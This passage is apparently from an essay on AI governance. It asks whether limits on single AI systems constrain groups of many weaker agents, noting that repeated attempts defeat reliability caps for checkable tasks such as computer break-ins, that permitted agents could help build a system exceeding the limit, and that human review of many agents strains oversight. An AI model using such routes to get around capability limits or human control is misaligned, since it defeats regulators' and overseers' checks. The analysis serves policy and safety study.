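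Some machine learning research can be judged reliably. An agent trying to make training faster can measure its speed, much as FunSearch measured the size of a cap set. Some researchers expect AI to be relatively good at this sort of work, which depends on running many experiments, and relatively bad at work that takes long, connected thought about an unclear problem. They therefore expect AI agents to speed up improvements in AI ability more than they speed up AI safety research.

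Experiments also need computing hardware. In one rough forecast, AI algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while effective research labour grew 1.6-fold and hardware grew fourfold. If hardware accounts for most of the improvement, extra agents would mostly wait for their experiments to run, and would also use chips the experiments need.

A laboratory may have to choose between a few expert-level agents and many weaker ones. Some models perform better when they use far more compute on each answer, so the first agents to match top experts could cost several times as much as a person. Suppose an expert-level agent costs ten times a human expert's wage and a mid-level agent costs a hundredth of that wage. The laboratory could then run 1,000 mid-level agents for the price of one expert-level agent. At λ = 0.5, having 1,000 times as many agents multiplies output by about 32, so the mid-level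 agents produce more in total if each produces more than about 3% of what an expert-level agent does. For work that mid-level agents cannot do at all, the expert-level agent is the better choice at any price. If prices keep falling quickly, laboratories may face this choice for only a few months.

### Limits on what one agent can do

Some proposals for regulating AI would limit how skilled any single system may be. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, would ban AGI but allow groups of weaker systems under strict human control, so the effect of his ban depends partly on what such groups can do.

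Tomašev and colleagues' *Distributional AGI Safety* supports the view that such limits do not cap what agents can do together. Aguirre defines AGI as highly autonomous, general and capable. A group can have all three properties even if no member does, for example when a general but weak lead directs skilled specialists. Limits on reliability have a similar gap. Suppose a rule permits only agents that succeed at some dangerous task in at most 10% of attempts. With an agent at that limit, anyone who can recognize success needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. This applies to breaking into a computer, because an attacker can usually tell whether the break-in worked.

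The opposite view is that no number of permitted agents can do tasks that depend on skilled judgment, as in Jones's O-ring sector. Results from AI teams partly support this. A team led by a weak model scored half as much as the same workers under a strong lead. In the program builds, no team made up only of weaker models matched the strongest model when it had the same instructions. A limit on individual skill would remove strong leads as well as strong workers, although people could lead instead.

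The limit would therefore protect least where success is easy to check and more where only an expert can judge the result. Even that stronger protection may not last. Some of the work that improves AI is easy to check, so a large group of permitted agents could help build a system that breaks the limit, which is Bostrom's point about indirect reach. Work that used to need an expert also becomes easy to check whenever someone writes a good automatic test for it.

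Regulators who test one agent on one attempt will underestimate what a user with a thousand copies could do. A more informative test would give the agents a lead, a realistic checker and as many attempts as a determined user could afford. Regulators could also directly restrict the number of copies by limiting the total compute a group uses.

Aguirre's condition of strict human control becomes harder to meet as groups of agents grow. If 1,000 agents each submit one piece of work a day and a person needs ten minutes to review it, the reviews take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working full time. Cutting the review to one minute would reduce that to two people, but they would probably miss more mistakes.
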